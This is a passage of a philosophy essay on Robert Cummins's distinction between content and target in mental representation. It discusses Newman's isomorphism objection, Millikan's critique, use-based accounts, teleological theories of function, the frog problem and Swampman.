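The loop example assumed that "next to" on the page corresponds to "next to" on the road. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed how much depends on such assumptions. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

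In his argument, *R* is any relation on a set *A*, and *B* is any set with the same number of members. We choose any one-to-one function *f* from *A* onto *B*, then define a relation *S* on *B* that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*. This definition makes the two structures isomorphic. *S* may be a relation that nobody would have a reason to mention, but a mathematician can treat any set of pairs as a relation.

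The trick works on the loop. Say that two stops are "neighbours\*" if they are Harbour and Market, Market and Library, or Library and Station. Station and Harbour are next to each other on the road, but they are not neighbours\*. The row of dots is isomorphic to the loop under this relation, so the error of shape disappears too. We could make the row isomorphic to any four teaspoons in the same way. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

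Allowing only relations that are natural in some sense, such as order and distance, would exclude ones like "neighbours\*" that amount to a list of pairs. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because there are many ordinary relations too. We can order the stops by their position on the road, their age or how many passengers use them, and the dots from left to right or by how much ink they contain. A row of four dots matches the stops under each of these relations, and some of the matches pair the same dot with different stops.

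Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, discusses the same objection as it applies to Millikan, who also requires an isomorphism between a set of representations and the things they represent. He argues that she can answer it because facts about function determine which of the many isomorphisms matters. But then the isomorphism requirement itself adds little to her explanation of content. Cummins can't give this answer, because he wants content to depend on structure and not on function.

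### Millikan's objection

Millikan makes a similar objection in her review of Cummins's book. When mathematicians call two structures isomorphic, the objects and relations in each have already been specified. But a map of Chicago is a piece of paper with ink on it, and we can divide it into parts and choose relations among them in indefinitely many ways. We could even treat each thing in the world, including the map, as one object with one property, and then everything would be an image of everything else. So Millikan thinks Cummins is not entitled to claim that a given map simply is or isn't isomorphic to Chicago.

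She then applies this to the chess program. She allows that the target is definite, since the program needs to represent the current position. But on a suitable reading, the same matrix could depict any chess position, so something must determine whether it depicts the current one correctly. Cummins can't say that this depends on how the program reads the matrix, or on how its designer meant the program to read it, because those are facts about use.

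The objection threatens Cummins's main example of error, in which the look-ahead routine needed a matrix for P2 but built one for P3. Suppose the two positions contain the same four pieces on different squares. We can pair each cell that contains a piece's symbol with the square where that piece stands in P2, and pair the sixty empty cells with the sixty empty squares in any way. Under this pairing, the matrix fits P2, so the routine made no mistake.

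Cummins could restore the error by requiring that neighbouring cells be paired with neighbouring squares. That leaves only eight pairings, the four rotations of the board and their mirror images, and P2 probably won't match the matrix under any of them. But a matrix for the mirror image of P2 would still count as a correct picture of P2, and a program that relied on it would try to move pieces from squares they are not on. Besides, the reason for this requirement is presumably that the program uses the row and column numbers to work out where a piece can move, which is a fact about how the program reads the matrix.

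Millikan also points out that, on Cummins's view, a system could apply a vehicle correctly and break down as a result, for instance because the vehicle is upside down relative to the mechanism that reads it. She finds this peculiar, but Cummins accepts it and uses an example in his book to show why.

### Cummins's answer

The example is a toy car called the Autobot, which Johnson describes in detail. A card with a jagged slit controls the steering. As the car moves, cogwheels on the rear axle pull the card through, and a pin attached to the steering follows the slit. If the bends in the slit match the turns of a maze, the car gets through. If someone puts the card in upside down, the car turns left where it should turn right and gets stuck. But the slit is still isomorphic to the path through the maze, with left bends now paired with right turns.

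Cummins compares the car to a traveller who gets lost by holding a map the wrong way round. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says this "is not the map's fault", since the information is there and the traveller has failed to exploit it. He therefore doesn't conclude that the card has begun to misrepresent the maze. He concedes that isomorphism never gives a vehicle just one content. He thinks this is harmless, since a system succeeds because its target is among the things the vehicle represents, and the number of others doesn't matter.

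Whether this is a good answer depends on the kind of ambiguity. Johnson distinguishes a vehicle that is isomorphic to many things from a vehicle that is isomorphic to one thing in many ways. A row of four dots fits our bus line, a tram line in another city and the four movements of a symphony. Cummins can deal with this first kind of ambiguity, because the function of the mechanism that uses the map makes the bus line the target, and the only remaining question is whether the row fits it. But the target does not determine the mapping between dots and stops. The passenger with the faulty map has the right bus line in mind, and the map fits that line under one of the 24 pairings, so Cummins has to say that the map is accurate and the passenger has misread it.

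Johnson goes further, arguing that if any isomorphism is enough to give a vehicle its content, it is hard to see how that content could fail to match a target with the same structure. She adds that we can't look for a mismatch until we can say what the content is. Her argument would be too strong as a general claim about mismatch, since a row of dots still fails to match a loop once we have fixed the relations, but it is right about errors of placement.

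Cummins could accept this result and classify every error of placement as a failure to exploit a correct representation, a kind of failure he already recognises in people who lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses. But then the chess program's mistake would belong in the same class, as would most everyday errors, and his theory of error would have little left to explain. People are seldom wrong about the overall shape of their surroundings. More often they are right about what sort of thing is there but wrong about where it is, or they mistake one person at the door for another.

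Cummins could instead give each part of a vehicle its own target. The program might have one intender whose function is to represent what stands on the square in row 2, column 6, another for the next square, and so on. On the map, the function of dot *b* would be to represent the position of the Market, so the map with two dots exchanged would be wrong after all. This reply treats the mapping rule as part of the theory of targets, where he accepts appeals to functions.

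But Cummins would still have to explain what the parts represent. The symbol for the bishop has no structure that resembles a bishop, or at least none that the program relies on. Millikan notices the same difficulty with simple detectors, which just "light up" when their targets are present. Cummins grants that detectors for quite different things might all respond in exactly the same way, in which case any content their signals share would be "disappearingly small". Something other than its structure must make a symbol stand for bishops rather than knights, and the obvious candidate is the part of the program that moves the piece diagonally.

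Millikan ended her discussion of the matrix by inviting Cummins to explain what determines its content, and he responded in the same issue of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* with *Reply to Millikan* (Cummins, 2000). The answer in his book does not meet her objection, because a target determines what the vehicle should fit but not how to read the vehicle.

Her own solution is that evolution, learning or a designer has fitted the reading mechanism to one mapping rule. The rule stays the same from game to game, while the entries in the matrix depend on what the program has just computed. Under this rule, the matrix for P3 depicts P3 whether the target is P2, P3 or some other position. Content then depends on use but not on the current target, so the program can still make mistakes.

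### Accounts that add use

Several philosophers who agree with Cummins that structure matters have therefore included use in their theories. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* gives two reasons. Isomorphisms are far too easy to find if we may pick any structure on the vehicles. And even when some representations are clearly isomorphic to what they represent, the system often doesn't rely on the isomorphism. The paper proposes that an isomorphism can help determine content only if the system uses it.

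Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie stay closest to Cummins. In *Notes toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004), they ground content in second-order resemblance. For example, the relations among levels of mercury in a thermometer resemble the relations among temperatures, even though a level of mercury is nothing like a temperature. They focus mainly on cases where the relations among the vehicles are physical, such as differences in height. Restricting the vehicles to physical relations rules out invented ones like "neighbours\*", but it places no such limit on relations in the world.

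O'Brien and Opie also hold that representation always involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation. In a mind, the interpretation is an effect of the vehicle on the system, such as a disposition to behave in a certain way towards the object. In Cummins's terms, resemblance supplies the content, and the nearest thing to a target is the object towards which the system is disposed to act. If the levels of mercury in a thermometer match both the temperature of a room and the age of its wallpaper, someone who reads the thermometer and opens a window shows by doing so that the temperature is what matters.

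Simms, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, doubts that resemblance can account for every kind of mental representation. He argues that a mind also has to represent abstract properties, combine representations into larger ones, and track things as they change. He thinks vehicles that don't resemble anything may be better suited to these tasks. For example, a person's name can stay the same as they grow up, but a portrait would have to change to remain a good likeness.

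Paweł Gładziejewski gives a more demanding account in *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016). He asks what makes an ordinary map useful to a traveller and looks for the same features in the brain. He arrives at four conditions, which we can illustrate with the bus map.

The first condition is that the vehicle has a structure similar to that of the thing it represents. Our map meets this condition if its dots, as the passenger reads them, are in the same order as the stops.

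Second, the vehicle has to guide action because of the similarity. If a passenger gets off at the third stop because the Library is the third dot, the order of the dots is part of the reason she gets where she wanted to go. The similarity would play no part in her success if she kept the map in her pocket and followed the crowd. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski later explain this condition in terms of intervention. If we made the map less similar to the line, passengers who relied on it should get lost more often.

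Third, the system must be able to use the vehicle when it is not in direct contact with the thing represented. The passenger can plan her journey at home, where she cannot perceive the bus. A footprint in wet cement matches the shape of the foot while the foot is in it, but nobody is yet using the print to stand in for an absent foot.

The last condition is that the system can detect that the vehicle is wrong. The passenger gets off where the map puts the Library, finds herself outside the Market, and concludes that her map is wrong. Gładziejewski thinks the brain meets this condition if it constantly predicts its sensory input and registers the difference between the predicted and actual input.

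On this account, the content is the arrangement the map shows when read in the way that guides the passenger's actions. The target is the part of the world in which she is acting, since a mismatch there will lead to failure. The requirement that similarity guides action is the main answer to Newman's objection, because it excludes relations that make no difference to what the passenger does. But the account still allows a difference between what a user does and what she is supposed to do. If she always holds the map upside down, her habit might seem to give it a new mapping rule, and something more, such as a function, would be needed to make the habit a mistake.

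Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes functions part of his account from the start. His main example is the "cognitive map" in the rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Each of its place cells fires when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat is resting or choosing a route, place cells also fire in sequences, and cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The relation "tends to activate" among the cells corresponds to the relation "is near" among the places. A rat can use this correspondence to find a short route to food by running through possible sequences before it moves.

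For Shea, a structural correspondence gives a system content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing has to be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, as the rat's brain is sensitive to which cells activate which. The relation in the world also has to matter to what the system does, as distance matters to an animal looking for food. And the correspondence has to help explain how the system performs its "task functions", which are roughly the outcomes that it achieves reliably and that natural selection, learning or their contribution to the animal's survival has stabilised. The explanation has to appeal to this correspondence directly, not merely to another that happens to accompany it.

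This answers the objection about "neighbours\*", since no rat finds food because its brain states match an arbitrary list of pairs. It also allows errors of placement. Each place cell stands for a particular place because it fires when the rat is there, so the mapping rule for the cells doesn't depend on the relations among them. If two cells strongly activate each other but stand for places that are far apart, the map is wrong, and we can't correct it by reassigning one of the cells to another place.

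Unlike Cummins, Shea doesn't need a separate theory of targets. The exploited correspondence determines what one cell's activation of another represents, which is that two places are near each other. The rat's surroundings then make the representation accurate or inaccurate. In Cummins's terms, the content is the layout that the connections among the cells indicate under the exploited correspondence, and the target is the layout of the places through which the rat has to travel. But functions help determine both, which Cummins hoped to avoid.

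### Can a state represent something it fails to resemble?

Adding use solves one problem, but these accounts can seem to create another by ruling out misrepresentation. If a state must resemble a thing to represent it, then a map that doesn't resemble the bus line represents something else that it does resemble, or nothing at all, rather than representing the line badly. Cummins avoids this problem because, on his view, a vehicle can have the bus line as its target without having it as its content. Anyone who makes resemblance a condition of being about the line needs another solution.

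One suggestion is that partial resemblance is enough. The four stops form six pairs, and under the mapping rule, the map that swaps Market and Library shows the correct order for five of them. If a map only has to order most pairs correctly to represent the line, this one represents it, though imperfectly.

The worst maps are a more serious problem than where to draw the boundary. A map that exchanges Harbour and Station is right about only one pair, and one that reverses the whole line is wrong about all six. Both would badly mislead a passenger. But if a map has to get more than half of the pairs right to represent the line, neither map represents it, so neither misrepresents it. It would be strange if adding errors to an inaccurate map of the line could stop it from being a map of the line at all.

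The degree of resemblance also cannot determine what a map is about. Cummins discusses a system that navigates one place with a map that perfectly fits a slightly different place. In Johnson's version, the system is in East Lansing and its map fits an imaginary town called East Splansing. The map resembles East Splansing more closely, but we have to compare it with East Lansing to explain where the system goes right and wrong. Partial resemblance can measure accuracy only after something else has settled what the map should fit.

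Another suggestion is that a representation needs only the function of resembling its object. Ghins takes a broadly similar position in *The structural view of representation*, although he writes mostly about scientific representation and appeals to users rather than biological functions. He holds that a user represents in some context, with a target in mind. Transferring structure from the target to the representation is necessary but not sufficient for success, so a model that lacks the right structure can still be a failed model of its target.

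This deals with the reversed map, but it only explains what the map is supposed to fit. A map that swaps Market and Library and a map that swaps Harbour and Station both fail to perform their function, but they will send passengers to different places. To say how each one fails, we need to know what order it shows, which requires a mapping rule. The function of resembling the line serves as Cummins's target, and we still need a separate notion of content.

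Millikan fills this gap by considering whole schemes of representation. She thinks Cummins focuses too much on the structure inside a single representation and too little on the relations among all the representations a system could produce. A single bee dance has little structure of its own, and the interesting structure lies in the relations among the possible dances. She thinks sentences work similarly. "John loves Jane" differs from "June loves John" in ways that reflect a difference between two possible situations, although neither sentence looks like the situation it describes.

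For the bus map, this means considering all 24 orders in which the map-maker could draw the four dots, and all 24 orders in which a bus could visit the four stops. The mapping rule pairs each map with one possible route, and swapping two dots on a map corresponds to swapping two stops on its route. The map with *c* before *b* also belongs to this scheme, and it represents a route on which the Library comes before the Market. No bus follows that route, so the map is wrong about the actual line, which corresponds to another map in the scheme. The same explanation applies to the reversed map.

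The relations among the 24 maps alone do not determine the mapping rule, however. Suppose *b* stands for the Library and *c* for the Market on every map. Each map now goes with a different route than before, but exchanging the second and third dots still goes with exchanging the second and third stops. The new rule preserves such relations as well as the old one, and so do the other 22 possible rules. Looking at the whole scheme explains how a single map can have a definite content that fits nothing real, but to find out which content it has, we still have to look at how passengers read the maps or how someone designed them to be read.

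### Doubts about structural representation

Some philosophers doubt that structural representations are a special kind of representation. Philosophers usually contrast them with receptors, which are states that some condition in the world triggers and that then trigger something else. The metal strip in an old thermostat, for example, bends as the room gets warmer until it switches off the heating. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that we gain nothing by calling such a state a representation, because we can explain everything it does by saying that it responds to one thing and causes another. He thought internal maps and models were different, since they work by standing in for what they represent.

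Marco Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021) that this difference between receptors and structural representations does not hold. He takes Gładziejewski's four conditions as the most demanding account available and argues that some receptors meet all of them. A thermostat shows how a receptor could meet the first two. The degrees to which its metal strip can bend have the same order as the temperatures, and the thermostat keeps the room comfortable because of that match. Facchin holds that some receptors also meet the other two, since they operate without direct contact with what they respond to and help detect errors. He concludes that if receptors merely pass on causes and effects, then so do structural representations.

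Marc Artiga has also questioned whether the usual definitions of structural representation pick out a distinctive kind of representation, partly because structural similarity is so common. Almost any signal that comes in degrees has an order, and so does whatever it varies with. If that is enough for a structural representation, the term covers fuel gauges, thermometers and most cells in the nervous system, and we learn little about how something works by calling it a structural representation.

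Shea suggests distinguishing organised systems of signs from structural representations. A system of signs is organised if some property of the signs varies systematically with what they represent. For instance, a group of cells might fire faster the more objects an animal sees. Later processes can respond suitably to each firing rate, and this may be useful to the animal, but it does not follow that the relation between two rates represents anything. In a structural representation, a relation between two or more vehicles has content of its own. The hippocampal map is supposed to be an example.

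On this test, the metal strip is not a structural representation. The thermostat responds only to how far the strip is currently bent and does not use the relations between different degrees of bending. The rat's brain does use the relations between place cells, following them from cell to cell to plan a route. The bee dance probably fails the test, like the strip, even though it was Millikan's example of an isomorphism. A bee that watches a dance flies in the direction it indicates and, as far as anyone knows, does not need to compare it with any other dance.

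This answers Facchin only in part. It shows that some systems use relations among their states in a way that simple receptors do not, but he could reply that this is just a more complicated chain of causes and effects. The test also limits the cases in which structure could settle content. If a system responds to its states one at a time, as a thermostat does, the order among them contributes nothing to its success, and any content they have must come from what they respond to and what they cause.

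## What makes something the target of a representation?

Cummins keeps functions out of his theory of content, but he relies on them to explain targets. The matrix for P3 is an error because the look-ahead routine's function was to represent a different position. Philosophers disagree about what gives a mechanism a function, and their theories differ on what a frog's brain is supposed to represent. On some of these theories, a creature could have a brain exactly like a person's without any part of it being supposed to represent anything.

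### From function to target

On Cummins's account, an intender's function and the state of the world together fix the target. The function supplies a description, such as "the current position", and the target is whatever fits that description at the time. The target does not depend on the vehicle, so it is the same whichever matrix the program builds.

Johnson quotes Cummins's explanation of where *D* comes from. Cummins writes that the target is what the system "expects to find" when it looks up the vehicle. He means that the system is designed on assumptions about what each intender will represent, not that it literally expects anything. For example, the routine that chooses a move works out the legal moves from the matrix stored under CURRENT_POSITION without checking that the matrix fits the board.

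Johnson tests this idea on a program she once wrote to average five grades. A mistake in a loop made the program count six grades instead of five. Given 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, it divided their sum, 379, by 6 and got about 63.2 instead of 75.8. If "function" is meant in the mathematical sense, a program's function is whatever it computes, so the function of the variable *Average* is to hold the sum divided by six. It does hold that number, so there is no error. To find an error, we have to say that the variable's *purpose* was to hold the average of five grades. But that purpose seems to come from what Johnson had in mind, and Cummins wants a theory that doesn't presuppose minds.

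He could borrow a theory of functions from biology, but Johnson reports that he finds the existing ones unsuitable. They assign functions to types of thing, as when biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, whereas the same type of vehicle can have different targets on different occasions. This problem seems manageable, because an intender can have one lasting function, and that function and the circumstances can together determine the function of each vehicle it produces. Millikan's theory already includes something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that new items can derive their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. On that view, even a matrix that no program has built before can have a function.

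Four years before his book, Cummins (1992) suggested another source for targets in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*. He rejected conceptual role semantics as a theory of content, but called it "a plausible theory of targets". The chess program illustrates the appeal of this view. The rest of the program uses the variable CURRENT_POSITION to work out which moves are legal now, and then makes one of them. Only a description of the current position is suitable for that role. The variable has this role whichever matrix the program stores in it, so storing the wrong matrix can still be an error.

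However, a role may not always determine the target. Suppose the routine that updates CURRENT_POSITION always runs one move late. The routines that read the variable need the current position, but the updating routine always supplies the previous one. Most programmers would blame the updating routine. But a complete list of the program's causes and effects would include both facts, and we could not tell from it which routine is working correctly.

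### Functions from history

Most defenders of teleological theories define a thing's function by its history. In Karen Neander's formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes responsible for the part. A damaged pineal gland therefore still has the function of secreting melatonin. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. The forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not defective because they can't be used to fly.

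Millikan applies this idea to representations by looking at the mechanism that uses them, which she calls the consumer. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so a splash is supposed to correspond to danger at that place and time. In Cummins's terms, *D* is "danger here and now", and the world determines whether there is any. Past successes fix the description, so a beaver that splashes at a floating log has made a mistake.

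Millikan thinks Cummins leaves out part of a vehicle's function. On his account, a vehicle first has a target, and the system then uses the result as a belief or a desire. But suppose the chess program stores a matrix as its goal position. That matrix need not fit the present board, and the program's job is to make the board fit the matrix. For Millikan, we can't say what a vehicle is supposed to correspond to until we know whether its job is to describe how things are or to guide the system in changing them. She objects that Cummins doesn't explain why this part of a vehicle's intended role has no bearing on its target.

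Shea's task functions can depend on more kinds of history. Learning from feedback or the individual's own survival can stabilise an outcome, as well as natural selection. Someone who learned to juggle last month can therefore have mechanisms whose function is to represent where the balls are, although juggling didn't benefit her ancestors. Training might stabilise outcomes in a neural network in much the same way. The outcome must also be robust, which means the system can produce it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes does.

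In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, Robert Rupert (2021) objects that much of what psychologists explain is neither a success nor a failure. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Psychologists explain such effects by appealing to representations, but it is hard to say what the person has succeeded or failed at. Rupert also gives delusions and doodles as examples.

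This objection is less serious for a theory of targets than for Shea's theory of content. The mechanism that recognises words got its function when the person learned to read, and it can keep that function even when it has an odd side effect. Rupert considers a similar reply on Shea's behalf but doubts that Shea can use it, because Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way. Cummins has no such requirement, and on his theory the vehicle's content doesn't depend on a success.

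### Functions from present role

Cummins proposed one of the main alternatives to historical theories in 1975, before he wrote about targets. On this view, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. A physiologist can explain how the body circulates blood by describing what the heart, valves and vessels each contribute, without knowing how any of them evolved. Similarly, the function of CURRENT_POSITION is to represent the board, because that is how it contributes to the program's capacity to play chess.

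If a part's function is the contribution it now makes, then a broken part that no longer contributes has no function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to this problem. Some philosophers count a part as malfunctioning if its behaviour is statistically abnormal for its type. Others argue that biology can manage without a notion of malfunction. Cummins can hardly accept the second view for intenders, because he introduced targets to explain error. The statistical view has trouble with common faults. If most copies of the chess program updated CURRENT_POSITION one move late, then storing the previous position would be normal, and the few copies that worked properly would count as malfunctioning.

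We also have to decide which capacity to analyse. A computer running the chess program can both win games and warm the room. Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini avoid an arbitrary choice by connecting functions to what is good for an organism. For Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. For Piccinini, a function is a regular contribution to biological goals such as survival, reproduction and helping relatives. But the chess program has no biological goals, so its variables must get their purpose from something else.

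### Functions that people assign

A variable's target most obviously comes from the programmer. The target of Johnson's variable *Average* is the average of five grades because that is what she wanted the program to calculate. But her intention is itself a mental state about grades. Shea points out that if every representation got its meaning from someone's thoughts, the explanation would never end, because thoughts are representations too. Shea allows that designers can give things functions, but Rupert notes that he mostly sets such cases aside for this reason. Millikan tries to stop the regress by explaining a designer's intentions by their natural history. She argues that conscious purposes have proper functions, and that these coincide with what the person has in mind. On this view, the programmer's intention does give the variable its target, but natural selection ultimately explains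 how anyone can have such an intention.

An observer might also assign the function afterwards. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, discusses a theory on which the brain plans a reach by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the object, to get the distance and direction the hand has to move. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, if he knew where his ship and the treasure each lay relative to his home port. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone that some state of the brain stands for the position of a hand. Egan distinguishes the mathematical content of such a state from its cognitive content, which concerns things like hands and cups. She treats cognitive content as a gloss that theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain.

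Egan's view is about content, but one could extend it to targets. Theorists who study reaching start by assuming that people usually succeed in grasping things. This lets them say that a certain state ought to fit the position of the hand, and that the state was wrong when someone knocked over a cup. A theorist studying a different ability might give the same state another target.

Cummins would probably object, because he argues that we can't define representation in terms of thought if we also want representations to explain thought. A theory in which the interpreter assigns only targets would avoid the worst of this problem, because structure would still determine content and content could still explain behaviour. But on that theory, nobody could make a mistake unless someone was prepared to interpret them.

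### What should the frog represent?

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Suppose that a sheet of cells in its brain works as a map of things to snap at, with activity at each point marking a different direction. People could agree that the map now marks something ahead and slightly to the left, but still disagree about whether it is supposed to show where the flies are, where the food is, or where there are small, dark, moving things.

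Fodor's objection that natural selection can't distinguish between flies and specks applies to the map's target too. A related problem arises even in a pond where many of the specks aren't flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them climb higher to better summer pasture, which keeps them healthy. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, it favoured the frog's visual system both because the system responded to specks and because this helped the frog catch them and so eat.

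Defenders of historical functions have given at least four accounts of what the frog's state represents, and each implies an answer about the map's target. Millikan considers the system that catches prey. That system fed the frog's ancestors when the map marked food, so the map is supposed to show food. Neander considers the visual system that produces the map. It can't detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. In her view, its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Agar combines the two into small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why these properties usually go together, here roughly flies.

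These answers differ on particular mistakes. Suppose the frog's map marks an inedible pellet drifting past, then a dark, edible beetle, and then, because of a fault in the frog's brain, a pale, edible snail that isn't moving.

| Target of the map | Drifting pellet | Dark beetle | Motionless snail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving things | Correct | Correct | Error |
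| Small, dark, moving food | Error | Correct | Error |
| Flies | Error | Error | Error |

Every answer allows for some errors. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or their own legs, and this is an error on all four views.

Millikan's account may make the target too specific. Flies that carried a disease, or that had a crow standing beside them, didn't benefit the frog's ancestors. If past benefits determine the target, the map seems to have the function of showing healthy food with no crows nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no signals that detailed, so it can't have the function of marking anything so specific. Martínez has disputed this reply, and a dark speck may not be a good enough sign of food to pass the same test. Shea's account may have a similar problem, because the outcome that selection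 stabilised was presumably that the frog got fed, and infected flies didn't contribute to that either.

Theories based on present role can assign a different target when the frog's circumstances change. If the frog is moved to a tank where the only small, dark, moving things are inedible pellets, its history stays the same, so on Millikan's view it now makes one mistake after another. But the map no longer helps to feed the frog, and the best account of what it contributes to the frog's present abilities may be that it helps the tongue to hit moving specks, which it does very well. Nanay could still say the target is food, because marking food would benefit the frog if there were any.

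If the target depends on an interpreter, an ecologist who studies feeding can say that the map should show food, and a neuroscientist who studies the retina can say that it should show specks, without disagreeing about anything in the frog. Noam Chomsky, whom Egan quotes, goes further and denies that it is meaningful to ask about the content of the frog's state, because the scientific theory of frog vision doesn't use the idea of content. Egan thinks this view counts any intermediate state of an intelligent system as a representation, when most surely are not.

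Separating content from target also allows a compromise between Neander and Millikan. The visual system's responses could determine the content, as they do for Neander, while the feeding system's needs determine the target, as they do for Millikan. The frog would then represent a speck when it ought to represent food, which does little harm in a pond where most specks are edible.

The same compromise helps with an imaginary example that Paul Pietroski used against Millikan. Creatures called kimu evolve a mechanism that responds to red, and they enjoy the state it produces. They climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag even if it were in the middle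 of a pack of them. On the compromise view, the state represents red but is supposed to mark safe places, so the flag causes an error. Cummins could not accept this as it stands, because he does not think causes determine content. But his distinction between content and target lets us keep what is plausible in both Neander's view and Millikan's.

### A creature without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, and nobody notices the difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped any part of Swampman. If functions come only from history, his eyes and brain have no functions and his representations have no targets.

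On Cummins's theory of content, however, Swampman's brain represents exactly what Davidson's does, because the two have the same structure. Suppose Swampman misjudges the height of a step and falls. His visual system produced a layout in which the step is lower than it is, which explains his fall as well as it would have explained Davidson's. But if the layout was never supposed to fit the step, it was not an error.

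*Teleosemantics and Swampman* makes a similar distinction. Davidson's brain contains a model that is supposed to fit his house, because the house helped to form it. Swampman's brain contains an identical structure, but it fits the house only by luck, as a rock found on a walk might happen to have the same shape. One could still use the rock to find the rooms. The paper therefore allows Swampman a "pragmatic" kind of content, which depends on what he is disposed to apply his internal structures to.

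Pragmatic content can fail to determine what a structure is supposed to fit, even where ordinary content does. Imagine that one of Davidson's internal structures fits elms and beeches equally well, and neither perfectly. If elms shaped it, its inaccuracies are mistakes about elms. No tree shaped Swampman's copy, so there is no reason to call its inaccuracies mistakes about one kind of tree rather than the other. Or suppose both men were moved to a planet slightly different from Earth. We could list the things Davidson now got wrong, but we couldn't do the same for Swampman, because his structures were never supposed to fit Earth.

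On Shea's theory, Swampman lacks targets only temporarily. At first nothing has stabilised his behaviour, but he soon learns from his mistakes and keeps himself alive by finding food, and these processes give his mechanisms functions. On theories based on present role, he can have targets immediately, because his visual system helps him walk around just as Davidson's does, although on Piccinini's version this may depend on whether he counts as a member of the human population. If targets depend on an interpreter, he can have them as soon as someone tries to explain what he does.

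Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts, and regard this as a strong objection to historical theories. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is false. Thought without the right history may seem possible, just as water without H₂O once did. Papineau answers that a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world need not cover a creature that has never existed. To weaken the intuition, Fred Dretske imagines a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on its dashboard would move as the fuel ran down, but it would not have the function of showing how much was left.

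Cummins can deny that Swampman makes errors without denying that he has representations. But on Cummins's account a belief is an application, and an application needs a target. If Swampman has no targets, he doesn't believe that the step is low, or anything else. Cummins would have to accept this or choose a theory of functions that doesn't depend on history.

### Does the distinction only move the difficulty?

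A critic might object that Cummins explains one kind of representation by assuming another. He defines a target in terms of "the function of representing" something, yet he insists that a definition of representation must not use semantic terms such as "means" and "refers", because it would then be circular.

He can answer that he defines content first, in terms of structure. He can then describe an intender's function, without using semantic terms, as producing something with the same structure as its target. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an imaginary machine that takes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic to make a scale model. The machine's function is to copy shapes, so it fails if its copy of a hat is misshapen, but not if the copy is the wrong colour. We can understand this function without first understanding representation.

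This answer works only if structure alone can determine content. Millikan objected that a mapping rule is also needed, and that the rule depends on how the system is designed to read its vehicles. If the rule depends on the function of representing a target, and that function depends on the rule, the account is circular after all.

One way out is to let history fix the rule and the target together. Let *f* be the mapping rule, so that *f*(*v*) is what the vehicle *v* shows. The producer's job is to make a vehicle for which

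*f*(*v*) = *D*(*w*),

and the past occasions on which this equation held are the ones that explain the consumer's success. Neither side mentions representation. The drawback is that history then constrains only the pair. Take any one-to-one relabelling *g* of the things a vehicle might show. Since *g*(*f*(*v*)) = *g*(*D*(*w*)) holds exactly when the first equation does, the relabelled pair fits the same history equally well.

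This kind of indeterminacy is harmless because the same applications are errors under both pairs. We might describe the trout's map as showing where insects are, or where they appear to be from under the water. If each apparent position corresponds to exactly one real position, the trout makes the same mistakes under either description. But food and dark specks don't correspond in this way. A pellet is a dark speck but not food, so whether the frog has made a mistake depends on which description we use.

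Cummins also accused use theories of making explanations empty, and *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) extends the charge to most definitions of "function", so it could apply to targets as well. On a historical theory, saying that the frog's map has food as its target tells us something about why frogs have such a map. This isn't empty, but it doesn't tell us how the map guides the tongue today, because for that we need to know what the map shows.

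The frog problem began as an indeterminacy of content, and on Cummins's account it becomes an indeterminacy of targets. He expected something like this. At the start of his book, he compares his strategy to squeezing a balloon, which might only make it bulge somewhere else, and adds that "a new bulge would be welcome". The question is whether indeterminacy of targets is any easier to accept than indeterminacy of content.

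There is some reason to think we can tolerate indeterminate targets. To predict where the frog's tongue will go, we need to know which direction its map marks, but not whether the map was supposed to show food or specks. Cummins can therefore explain the behaviour without settling the target. Karl Bergman defends a comparable tolerance about content, arguing that some representations really are indeterminate and that this is no more disastrous than vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but a single grain is clearly not a heap. Likewise, the frog that snaps at its own leg has clearly made a mistake, whichever target we choose.

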